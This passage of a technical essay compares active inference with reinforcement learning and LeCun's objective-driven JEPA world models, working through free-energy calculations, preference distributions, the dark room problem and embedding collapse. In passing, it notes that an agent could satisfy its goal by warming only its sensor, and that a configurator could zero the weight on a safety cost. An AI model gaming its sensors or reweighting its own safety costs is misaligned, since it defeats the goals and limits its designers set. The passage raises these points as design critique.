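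To check this, Millidge and colleagues built a hybrid, an active inference agent whose goal was encoded in the likelihood of observations. The information gain disappeared from its objective. In a partly observed world, the hybrid's objective matched that of control as inference in a fully observed one. They also note that ordinary active inference in a fully observed world is equivalent to KL control.

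Da Costa and colleagues agree that control as inference is among the closest relatives of active inference, but they describe the difference another way. They say control as inference minimises risk, while active inference minimises both risk and ambiguity. In Millidge and colleagues' derivation, however, control as inference has an ambiguity term of its own when the world is only partly observed. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because researchers usually formulate control as inference for fully observed worlds, where there is no ambiguity to minimise.

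### Does exploration come with the objective?

Advocates of active inference answer the objection that P* is a reward under another name by pointing to how their agents explore. Da Costa and colleagues write that most reinforcement learning agents explore by adding randomness to their choices, and that others get an ad hoc bonus for information. An active inference agent needs neither, because G scores a policy's expected effect on the agent's beliefs as well as the states it would reach. The agent explores until it has resolved enough uncertainty for its goals to dominate its choices. They argue that a reward that depends only on states does not produce this behaviour.

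Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, tested this contrast against the best a reward maximiser can do. Wei, who worked at the research laboratory of VERSES, a company with a strong stake in active inference, took G as given and asked how much reward an agent loses by using it.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the standard of comparison. An agent following it treats its beliefs as part of its situation and plans knowing that future observations will change them. It receives no bonus for information, but it still explores whenever knowing more would let it collect more reward later. Wei points out that researchers have long known this, and that reinforcement learning agents trained to approximate the policy also explore in a structured way.

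The usual active inference agent scores fixed action sequences using its current beliefs, which control engineers call open-loop planning. If such a planner scored sequences only by reward, it would assign no value to a cue. Wei defines the value of information as the difference in expected reward between the Bayes-optimal policy and this naive planner. G adds epistemic value to the naive planner's reward, and Wei's main result, a bound on the reward the agent loses, shows how this compensates for the planner's failure to account for what it will learn later. On this account, epistemic value approximates the value of information.

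The food example shows how rough the approximation can be. Take ln P* as the reward and suppose the agent has two moves. If it reads the informative cue first, it can go straight to the food on its second move, for a reward of −0.288. Without the information, its best second move is to read another cue, for −1.609. The information is therefore worth 1.322 nats. If the agent has only one move, the information is worth nothing, yet the cue's credit in G is 0.693 nats in both cases. Larger differences in reward between outcomes would increase the value of the information but not the credit.

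Wei also warns that the information gain in G may leave the agent "distracted" from its task by collecting more information. An ordinary reward function gives the agent a reason to become certain, since certainty lets it choose better, but the information gain adds a reward that the agent can get only while uncertainty remains.

The advocates are right that G's information term is useful in practice, because computing a Bayes-optimal policy is infeasible in most large problems, and the term is easy to compute and usually leads the agent to gather information before it acts. But directed exploration does not distinguish active inference from reward maximisation in principle. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also argue that the information term is there by construction, so it is unclear whether G follows from the theory any more than a hand-made bonus does.

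### One goal, four preference distributions

The choice of P* has large effects even when the goal stays the same. Torresan and colleagues put agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and gave them the goal of reaching the bottom right corner. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their four actions did. Each episode had five time steps, so the agents made four moves and had 256 possible policies. Only the six policies that go down twice and right twice, in some order, reach the goal.

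Torresan and colleagues wrote the goal in four ways. A "hard" preference distribution put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a "soft" one spread it over the grid according to distance from the target. Either kind could be the same at every step or differ at each step to mark out a route through intermediate tiles. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Result |
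|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | Every agent succeeded in every episode from the 8th on |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the 17th episode |
| Soft, final goal only | Slower still, with a sharp drop around the 50th episode; on the goal tile 15% of the time |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a milder drop; on the goal tile 14.2% of the time |

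An agent can be on the goal tile only at the last of the five steps, so the percentages in the table cannot exceed 20%. The difference between 15% and 14.2% is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind. Intermediate goals had a clear effect, but agents that followed a marked route settled on one path and learned less about what their actions did elsewhere. Those with only a final goal eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

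The lottery problem also turned up in this experiment. Agents with only a final goal came to rate some failing policies above the successful ones because they had seldom tried them. Suppose that P* gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. If an agent is sure that it will be on an ordinary tile, its risk for that step is −ln 0.01 = 4.605 nats. If it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine tiles, the risk is only 1.906. A successful route crosses three ordinary tiles before the goal, so its total risk over four steps is 13.9, compared with 7.6 for a route whose every step is completely uncertain. An agent that added up expected ln P* instead would get −13.9 for the successful route and −16.4 for the uncertain one, and would choose correctly.

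Two other parts of the design limited the damage. Variational free energy was high for the unfamiliar policies, which counted against them. The agents also pooled the probabilities of policies with the same next action, so one overrated policy rarely determined what they did. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit, since the effect leads agents to try neglected actions and learn about them. That holds while the agent's uncertainty comes from lack of experience. If an action's results stayed random however often the agent tried it, the lower score would persist.

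Agents with hard preferences and a marked route avoided the problem because they could achieve their P* at every step. They could match each distribution almost perfectly by standing on the right tile, and no vague prediction scores better than a match. But the designer has to know the solution beforehand to write such a P*.

### Does active inference remove the work of designing rewards?

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In reinforcement learning terms, their soft and hard goals correspond directly to dense rewards, which give the agent feedback throughout a task, and sparse rewards, which give it feedback only at the end. Their intermediate goals correspond to reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. In larger applications, researchers often take the reward signal from a reinforcement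 learning benchmark, feed it to the agent as an observation, and write a P* that favours high values of it, so whoever designed the benchmark's reward also designed the agent's preferences.

Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, claims the opposite in *The Missing Reward* (2025). The paper responds to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of human-made data. Wen objects that somebody would have to write and keep adjusting a reward function for every goal, so the work would only move from preparing data to preparing rewards. Active inference is supposed to remove this work by replacing external rewards with a built-in drive to minimise free energy. A large language model would serve as the agent's generative model, and people would state their preferences in ordinary language.

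Wen gives the example of a laboratory assistant running an enzyme test when an indicator shows that the solution has turned acidic. A robot rewarded for finishing quickly might pour in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but Wen argues that they would have to foresee every such hazard. The active inference assistant measures the acidity first, then corrects it drop by drop. The paper is conceptual, and the scores in the example are illustrative, not the output of a working system.

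In the example, the designer does not have to write a separate bonus for measuring before pouring, because G already includes the value of information (a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would also measure first if the measurement helped it avoid harm). But the assistant avoids the spill because someone foresaw the hazard and wrote a preference that no corrosive reagent should touch the bench or the researcher, just as an engineer would have to write a penalty. Da Costa and colleagues count the transparency of preferences as an advantage of active inference, and they state that the user specifies them. An agent might instead learn its preferences from experience or from experts, but reinforcement learning agents can learn rewards too.

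Wen's rules also carry weights: 0.95 for avoiding spills, 0.90 for keeping the enzyme active, 0.85 for finishing within 30 minutes, 0.80 for not wasting reagent and 0.75 for keeping a detailed log. Wen does not explain how these enter G. If each is the probability that P* gives to keeping the rule, then the penalty for a spill is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 nats, while the combined penalty for finishing late and wasting reagent is 3.12. The assistant would therefore choose a guaranteed spill over being both late and wasteful. Raising the spill rule's weight to 0.999 would raise its penalty to 6.91 nats, more than the 6.42 for breaking the other four rules together. Engineers do the same work of finding and correcting such numbers when they design a reward.

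## Can a goal be stored as a prediction without distorting what the agent believes?

In the corridor example, the designer gave the robot the goal of keeping the door shut by assigning "closed" a prior probability of 0.95. Bayes' rule uses that number like any other expectation about the door. When the draught sensor fires, the probability that the door is open is 0.045 / 0.235 = 0.19, compared with 0.82 under the even prior. The robot now concludes from the same evidence that the door is probably shut, only because the designer made that its goal.

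Philosophers describe the difficulty in terms of direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a goal should lead the agent to change the world. If both are stored as predictions in one model, the agent can't tell from a mismatch with its senses whether to revise the prediction or act to make it true.

### Believing 36 when the sensor reads 35

Suppose an agent expects a temperature of 37 degrees, with a variance of 1, and its sensor reads 35, also with a variance of 1. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the agent's best estimate weights each number by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance:

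belief = (37/σ<sub>p</sub>² + 35/σ<sub>s</sub>²) / (1/σ<sub>p</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>s</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>p</sub>² is the variance of the expectation and σ<sub>s</sub>² that of the sensor. With equal variances, the agent believes the temperature is 36. With a noisier sensor, of variance 4, it believes the temperature is (37 + 8.75) / 1.25 = 36.6. Both answers are right if 37 is a forecast, since a doctor should give less weight to a poor thermometer than to a good one. But if 37 is a goal, both are wrong, because wanting the temperature to be 37 is no evidence that it is, and the error grows as the sensor gets noisier.

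The agent can remove the mismatch by turning on a heater until the sensor reads 37, but until then it believes the room is warmer than it is. If the heater is broken, this false belief persists when the agent most needs to know how cold the room is. The agent could also remove the mismatch by warming only the sensor, which is a safety problem.

A fixed expectation biases perception, but if the agent learns its expectation from experience, that expectation stops being a goal. If the temperature stays at 35 and each reading updates the expectation, then after nine readings the agent expects 35.2 and has little reason left to heat anything.

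*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises the same puzzle about thirst for predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to reduce prediction error. On these theories, people drink because they predict that they are drinking and then make the prediction true. But they could also remove the error by predicting that they won't drink, which is usually easier than finding water.

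One possible solution is to make some predictions "stubborn", a term Sun and Firestone take from Yon and colleagues' *The predictive brain as a stubborn scientist* (2019) for hypotheses that resist evidence. The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that this can work. In Sun and Firestone's account of his argument, thirsty people refrain from drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike, apparently by revising their predictions about what they do when thirsty. A theorist could add an exception for each case, but the list would soon describe what people do without explaining it.

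In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept that goals and beliefs are the same kind of state. They say that when a prediction doesn't match the evidence, precision determines whether the agent revises the prediction or acts to make it true. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or social learning. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations are temporarily more precise than the body's. They also describe a child who sees herself as a math whiz, discovers that she isn't that good, and revises the expectation, which turns something like a goal into something like a belief. This is plausible for people, but it would worry a designer, because a machine that fails often enough could lose the goal it was given.

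### Turning down the senses

In continuous formulations of active inference, where the agent adjusts its movements from moment to moment, the agent handles the conflict by giving less weight to sensory evidence while it moves. To raise its arm, it predicts the sensations of a rising arm, but the sensory evidence is that the arm is still. At full weight, this evidence would correct the prediction and the arm would not move. With less weight on the evidence, the prediction lasts long enough for the muscles to fulfil it.

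This is the same change as raising the sensor's variance from 1 to 4 in the temperature example, which moves the belief from 36 to 36.6, further from the reading of 35. The agent is therefore worse at noticing, while it acts, that the action is failing. In the extreme case, an agent could be as confident of 37 degrees as Friston's 2009 agent was of its looping path, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. If its sensor read 35, it would still believe the temperature was within a millionth of a degree of 37.

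Giving the sensor less weight also weakens the agent's drive to act. Free energy falls as the reading rises, at a rate equal to the gap between belief and reading divided by the sensor's variance. That rate is 1 nat per degree with a variance of 1, but with a variance of 4 the gap is 1.6 degrees and the rate is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. A designer can compensate by making the heater respond more strongly to the remaining error. Van de Cruys and colleagues appeal to the special role of proprioception, the body's sense of its own position, whose precise predictions drive movement directly. An agent can then discount one channel without discounting all of them, but it needs some way to set the weights.

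Proponents of active inference say that expectations about when to act and when to update are part of the generative model, but a robot's designer may have to supply them. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021), a review, describes a simple simulated vehicle that Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley built in 2017, whose behaviour depends on precision weights fixed in advance. The weights are then part of the goal, since the same expectation of 37 degrees can produce vigorous heating or little heating, depending on how they are set.

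In *Predictive Processing* (2020), Klein adds that an agent driven by prediction error can be too slow. Someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant needs to revise their model of the living room at once. If the error signal carries only "right" or "wrong", they need many guesses. If it carries the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it takes as much capacity as sending the picture. Klein quotes a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to control that acts in advance. Friston supports the free-energy principle by citing the same paper's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The two uses are compatible, but Klein's point favours agents that plan with their model over agents that wait for an error.

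### Keeping preferences apart from perception

The planning agents with A, B and C arrays avoid the conflict because they estimate hidden states without using C. They use P* only when scoring policies, in the risk term of G, which Torresan and colleagues describe as the contrast between how things are and how they should be.

The temperature agent can now believe the temperature is 35 and want it to be 37. Suppose it predicts 35 if it waits and 37 if it heats, each with a variance of 1, and P* is a normal distribution around 37 with the same variance. Waiting has a risk of 2 nats and heating has none, so if the policies are otherwise equal, the softmax gives heating a probability of 0.88. If the agent learns that the heater is broken, the risk of heating also rises to 2 nats, but the agent's estimate of the temperature stays at 35 and its preference stays at 37.

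Storing goals separately from predictions also solves a problem that Sun and Firestone raise in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, their reply to critics. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they bring less cash to prevent it. If predictions fulfil themselves through action, this one should make the person drink more. A planning agent would predict heavy drinking under one policy and moderate drinking under the other, and use P* to choose between them.

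In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which he considers deeply incompatible with active inference. His objection applies to an agent that keeps its goals and forecasts in one distribution. But a planning agent can keep them separate, predicting a 5% chance of success under every policy while its goal distribution P* gives success a probability of 0.95.

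Byrnes also argues that learning about the world and learning to act need different algorithms, because the observation that contradicts a prediction shows what the agent should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes says that the way to prevent wishful thinking is to keep desires separate from beliefs and update them differently, and that the literature on the free-energy principle encourages the opposite. This is fair criticism of the claim that perception and action are one process, but it has less force against the standard planning agent, whose P* stays fixed while its estimates change.

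The separation is incomplete because G still affects what the agent believes about its past actions. Torresan and colleagues' agents keep no record of their actions, so they infer which policy they have been following, using a softmax that includes G. If two policies fit the observations equally well and have G values of 1 and 2, the agent assigns a probability of 0.73 to having followed the one with the lower G, which has the better prospects. This hardly affects the agent's estimate of its position in their grid, because it can see where it is, but in a partly hidden world it could believe it was closer to its goal than it was. A log of past actions would prevent this error. Agents that plan by assuming success can make a related error, the lottery-ticket optimism that Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues corrected.

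In a comment thread about Byrnes's post, a defender of active inference explains that a goal is a probability distribution over future observations and that "belief" is a purely technical term for such a distribution. In that sense, "goals are beliefs" is true of these agents but not very informative. Most people would call P* a desire, because no observation revises it, it does not affect what the agent perceives, and the agent may be nearly certain that the outcome it favours will not happen.

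The goal still affects one belief, the agent's expectation that it will choose a policy with a low G. That expectation is derived from G, which already includes the agent's preferences, but it tends to be accurate because the agent acts on it. The planning agent avoids distorted beliefs because it no longer uses one state as both goal and forecast.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

The dark room problem tests whether reducing surprise can explain action without desires. According to this objection, which Friston and colleagues addressed in 2009, an agent that acts only to reduce surprise should stay in a dark, silent, empty room. The input there never changes, so it is easy to predict and therefore unsurprising.

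*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a dialogue between Friston, Thornton and Clark, examines whether a dark room's input is unsurprising because it hardly changes. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. The entropy of the sensory signal alone, H(s), is low in a dark room, but free energy concerns H(s|m), the average surprise under the model *m*. An animal that expects a rich environment finds the dark surprising and leaves, while animals that evolved in caves stay.

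Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to light and 0.1 to darkness at each moment. The table compares three places the agent could go, in nats per observation.

| Place | Entropy of the signal | Average surprise under the model | Divergence from the model's 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Always light | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Light 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

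Friston's answer explains why the agent would leave the dark room, where surprise is highest. But average surprise is lowest in a room that is always light, which may be just as empty. Sun and Firestone's second paper makes a similar argument with a "Homeostatic Room", which has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Someone who expected only to stay fed and warm should never want to leave. An agent that minimised divergence would instead choose the changing world, for the same reason that the agent with the 70/30 preference distribution chose the lottery.

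Appealing to hunger does not solve the problem either, although Friston and colleagues made a similar argument in 2009. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's remark that a person lying in the dark could predict the progress of hunger perfectly well, up to and including death. Once the agent's model learns what happens in the room, starvation is no longer surprising unless the agent keeps expecting to be fed, whatever the evidence. The argument therefore depends on the same kind of fixed prediction that distorts what the agent believes.

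Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, question the premise that the agent minimises only its current surprise. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period gains from learning about the world, even if leaving the room raises its prediction error for a while. They say this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had argued otherwise the same year in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* Curiosity also gives the agent a reason to leave only while it expects to learn something outside. Sun and Firestone object that people replay favourite songs and that terminally ill patients take trips they have always wanted to take, neither of which will do much to improve their future predictions. They also point out that "long-term" could mean a day or a lifetime.

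In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised a weighted sum of prediction errors. After studying it with a simulated agent, they conclude that the paradox comes mainly from the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model's purpose is to produce useful behaviour, it can keep predicting light in a dark place, and the resulting error can move the agent. This removes the paradox but accepts that the goal distorts what the agent believes. That may suit a vehicle that only has to steer towards a lamp, but an agent looking for a light switch has to know that the light is off.

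Whether a planning agent stays in a dark, empty room depends largely on P*, the distribution that encodes its preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that free energy is at its minimum when the agent's beliefs match its environment well and, if the agent has preferences, when the environment also matches what it values. If P* favours company and daylight, the agent has a reason to leave the room.

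### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay, the same kind of explanation would cover anything they did. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to people who talk to themselves or play music alone, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or an explanation that could fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone likewise argue that either people don't really make all these predictions about themselves, or the theory supplies a prediction for whatever they do, such as dancing because they predict that they won't stay still.

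Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the theory is highly testable, because once a theorist specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from reducing long-term prediction error. They add that belief-desire psychology is circular too, since it explains charity by a desire to be charitable. They call the expectations that drive action "optimistic". Sun and Firestone respond that optimism means predicting what one wants. A day of solitary meditation is an optimistic prediction for an ascetic but a gloomy one for someone hoping to feast with friends. The theorist therefore has to know an agent's desires before choosing the predictions that were supposed to replace them.

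Thornton made a related complaint in the 2012 dialogue. He imagines four robots that film football matches. All four reduce surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another expects images made only of blobs, so it has very low surprise and does nothing. A third searches the stadium for texture and ends up looking at a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. But the robot that does nothing has the lowest surprise of the four and is useless for filming football, so the designer still has to decide what the robot is for.

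In the dialogue, Friston compares the tautology in minimising surprise to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. He argues that the free-energy bound goes further by explaining why organisms that persist must perform some kind of perceptual inference. Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework whose value lies in the testable models it generates. Sun and Firestone accept that a framework need not be falsifiable, but ask which mental phenomena this one helps explain and what would count against using it.

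Byrnes applies that test to engineering. A thermostat can be described as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction true. But if two thermostats control one heater, or the heater can switch on only once an hour, it is much easier to work out what will happen by thinking in terms of feedback control. Byrnes, who has designed complicated control systems, says the active inference view would not have helped with that work. Byrnes also distinguishes a thermostat, which behaves as if it makes predictions, from a weather-forecasting computer, which makes them explicitly.

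A commenter replied that similar complaints would apply to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of classical physics that physicists find indispensable. Byrnes answered that anyone solving practical physics problems keeps running into Hamiltonian mechanics, whereas every concrete claim about brain algorithms that Byrnes had seen was easier to discuss without the free-energy principle. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov offered the DishBrain experiment as a counterexample. The experimenters drew on active inference and connected neurons grown in a dish to a simulated game of Pong, and the neurons showed apparent learning within five minutes. This shows that the theory can suggest experiments, though a commenter asked how the theory helps explain the result.

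Another defender, Jeff Beck, argued that the principle is meant to define an agent precisely, and that definitions are supposed to be tautologies. He thought that working out such a definition could expose contradictions in how people ordinarily talk about belief, as formal set theory exposed contradictions in everyday ideas about sets. Beck also granted that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning, because its proponents are more interested in how mind arises from matter than in designing better agents. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as philosophy, but it gives engineers no reason to adopt it.

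The charge of unfalsifiability matters less for an artificial agent than for a theory of people. A psychologist who sees someone leave a dark room has to infer the predictions that made them leave, and can always find some that fit. An engineer writes down P* and the rest of the model before switching the robot on. The model and the planning algorithm together imply how the robot should behave, and the engineer can check whether it behaves that way.

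## How does active inference compare with LeCun's objective-driven world models?

Yann LeCun's proposal starts from the observation that machines need far more experience than people to learn a task. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn not to take a bend too fast. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) attributes the difference to a world model. The teenager knows enough physics to predict that the car would skid. An agent with a good world model could likewise predict the results of possible actions and carry out only the promising ones.

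An active inference agent that plans does this too, so the comparison depends on whether the model represents probabilities and how goals affect the choice of plan. LeCun calls the 2022 document a position paper and says it offers a way to combine its ideas, but does not claim to have had them first. In later slides, LeCun (2023) calls the design "objective-driven AI".

### How LeCun's agent chooses an action

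The agent has six modules. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort", and the actor searches for actions that keep the total cost low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, for example by setting which information perception extracts.

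Suppose this agent controls the corridor robot, with a cost of 1 for each step at which the door is open and 0.2 for the power each push uses. Perception estimates that the door is open. The actor proposes sequences of four actions, and the world model predicts the state after each action. If the robot waits throughout, the total cost is 4. If it waits twice and then pushes, the cost is 2.2, and if it pushes at once, the cost is 0.2. The robot therefore pushes, then looks again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun's addition is to have the agent learn its world model from data.

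With so few options, the actor can compare every sequence. For continuous actions, such as how hard to push, LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. The agent can then calculate how a slight change in each action would alter the total cost, and adjust the whole sequence step by step.

The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the **intrinsic cost**, which the designer hard-wires. For a robot, it might measure overheating, low battery charge or excessive force on a joint, and include a drive to stand up or seek human company. TC is the **critic**, a trainable module that predicts future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. The critic lets the agent account for consequences beyond the steps it has simulated.

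LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and the configurator sets the weights. The configurator could give the term for extreme heat a weight near zero without changing the term itself, so immutable terms might not be enough to keep an agent within limits. LeCun says little about how the configurator would learn to choose the weights, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists building and training the configurator among the unsolved problems.

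Several features of LeCun's design have close counterparts in active inference. Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun's agent can train a separate network to copy the actions that planning produced, and later act without planning, much as amortisation gives an active inference agent habits. For long tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning, where each high-level "action" is a condition that the level below must satisfy. Commuting to work, for example, breaks down into driving to the station and catching a train, and eventually into muscle movements. Setting conditions for a lower level to satisfy resembles the way Friston's early agents moved to fulfil their predictions, although LeCun traces the idea to control theory.

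### Energies instead of probabilities

LeCun's models score possibilities with energies. An energy function F(x, y) gives a low number to things that go together, such as a snowy road and slow driving, and a higher number to things that don't. The numbers don't have to add up to anything. To turn them into probabilities, one uses the same kind of formula that turns rewards into P*:

P(y|x) = exp[−βF(x, y)] / ∫ exp[−βF(x, y′)] dy′

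The denominator covers every possible *y*. A computer can go through the dictionary when *y* is the next word of a sentence, but the calculation is infeasible when *y* is the next frame of a video. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) argue that an agent seldom needs the denominator, because choosing an option only requires knowing which one scores best.

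They acknowledge the drawback that energies have arbitrary units, which makes it hard to combine two separately trained models or to tell how uncertain a model is. Suppose a car is approaching a fork, and a model gives an energy of 0.2 to its turning left and 0.9 to its turning right. If β, which scales the energies when they are converted to probabilities, is 1, the probability of a left turn is 0.67. If β is 5, it is 0.97. The energies alone don't determine which probability is right. An active inference agent needs the actual probabilities because G subtracts information gain from surprise, and both depend on them.

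The corridor example shows how the two approaches are related. Let the energy of a door position and a sensor reading be −ln P(o, s). After the sensor fires, "open" has an energy of 0.799 and "closed" has 2.303. LeCun usually handles a hidden variable by taking the value with the lowest energy, and calls the result a "zero-temperature free energy". Here it is 0.799, exactly the variational free energy of the robot that jumped to certainty. If the agent instead combines the energies of both positions, it gets 0.598, which is the surprise. Dawid and LeCun also describe this second method but consider it computationally demanding in high dimensions. Taking only the lowest energy commits the agent to its best guess and ignores the 18% chance that the door is closed. To plan under uncertainty, LeCun's agent can draw several values of a hidden variable and predict a separate future for each.

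### How a JEPA learns without collapsing

Predicting video is also difficult because a network trained to output a single next frame learns the average of all the plausible frames, which is a blur. Much of the detail is useless anyway. A driver, for example, needs to know where the other cars will be but not how each leaf will move.

LeCun's answer is the **joint-embedding predictive architecture**, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present observation, *x*, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises it. Another turns the future observation, *y*, into a second embedding. A predictor estimates the second embedding from the first, and in a world model it also takes the agent's action as input. The energy is the prediction error, usually the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. For the car at the fork, the embeddings might hold its position and speed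 and leave out the trees. A latent variable, with one value for left and another for right, supplies the information that can't be inferred from the present observation.

This training has a trivial solution called collapse. If both encoders output the same constant for every input, the prediction error is always zero, but the embeddings contain no information about the input. A latent variable with too much capacity causes a similar failure, because it can give the predictor the answer without the predictor using the present observation.

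One way to prevent collapse is to show the network mismatched pairs, such as a video clip and the continuation of a different clip, and train it to give them high energy. LeCun argues against these contrastive methods because the number of mismatched pairs they need can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The alternative is a **regulariser**, a term in the training loss that penalises uninformative embeddings. In his 2022 paper, LeCun recommends VICReg, which keeps the spread of every component of the embedding above a threshold across a batch of examples and pushes the correlations between components towards zero. An encoder that outputs a constant has no spread, so the loss penalises it. To prevent the second kind of collapse, the designer limits the latent variable, for example by allowing it only a few values.

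In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a stricter regulariser called SIGReg. It requires the embeddings as a whole to follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same variance in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when the embeddings have many dimensions, so SIGReg projects them onto randomly chosen lines and checks whether the values along each line look Gaussian. A theorem guarantees that the full distribution is Gaussian if the values along every possible line are.

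Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, give an example of what VICReg misses. Embeddings spread evenly through a cube can be uncorrelated and have the same variances as Gaussian ones, so VICReg rates the two equally. But the cube has lower entropy, by 0.176 nats per dimension, or about 34 nats for a 192-dimensional embedding. SIGReg would detect the difference, because the projections of a cube are not exactly normal.

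### The two designs side by side

The table compares LeCun's design with the standard planning agent of active inference.

| | Active inference | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Hidden states and the observations they would cause | An embedding of the future observation |
| How it represents uncertainty | Probabilities | Unnormalised energies, with latent variables for alternative futures |
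| Where goals sit | The preference distribution, P* | A fixed intrinsic cost and a critic that learns to predict it |
| What a good plan minimises | Expected free energy, G | Total predicted cost |
| How exploration arises | G includes information gain | The designer can add curiosity to the intrinsic cost |
| How the agent learns its model | It updates probability tables from its own experience | It trains neural networks, largely on passive observation such as video |

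Some of these differences are matters of habit. Active inference researchers also use neural networks, and LeCun describes his proposed architecture as a factor graph, a standard way to represent probabilistic models. A cost or a reward also holds the same information as a preference distribution.

The two approaches treat uncertain outcomes differently. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed good outcome and a 70/30 lottery, the active inference agent took the lottery. LeCun's agent, with −ln P* as its cost, would take the guarantee, because its cost is 0.357 and the lottery's average cost is 0.611. LeCun also suggests adding the variance of the cost to the score to make the agent more cautious. If the variance has the same weight as the average cost, the lottery's score rises to 0.762.

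Active inference handles exploration better, at least in the basic versions of the two designs. In the food example, an agent that scored fixed sequences by cost alone would be indifferent between the informative cue and the blank one. LeCun addresses this with a curiosity term that draws the agent to places where its world model is inaccurate or uncertain. But the intrinsic cost takes only a state as input, and a state doesn't show how uncertain the world model is about it. The cost module would need another input, such as a measure of the model's past errors. Active inference avoids this problem because the agent calculates G from its beliefs.

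### What JEPA planners have done so far

Researchers have since built planners that use a JEPA as the world model, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is among the best known. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, explains that researchers train a large JEPA on internet video, add a lightweight predictor that takes actions as input, and use the result to plan a robot's movements. The robot can then manipulate objects without further training on the task ("zero-shot"). This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching. Huang also cites a systematic study by Terver and colleagues, in which planning with embeddings matched or outperformed planning with world models that reconstruct observations, particularly when rewards were sparse or unavailable.

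V-JEPA 2 plans with an encoder that is frozen or changes only slowly. LeWorldModel (2026) instead trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. According to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, it was the first JEPA world model to do this stably with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. Its loss has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. To plan, it tries many random action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. It then carries out one action and plans again.

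These systems test only part of the 2022 design. Their planning cost is the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, in one case with a term for the model's uncertainty. They don't need hard-wired drives or a configurator. Huang mentions a study that trained embeddings so that distance would reflect the cost of reaching a goal, which is close to the critic's role. So the results support planning with learned embeddings more than they support LeCun's account of how an agent should get its goals.

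JEPA planners are also a small part of research on world models. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classified 163 papers that implemented a world model and counted five JEPA models, compared with 63 that used diffusion, a method for generating images and video. The survey concentrates on models that generate observations, so it probably understates the share of JEPA work. LeCun has left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta's research division, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

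### Is a JEPA planner already doing active inference?

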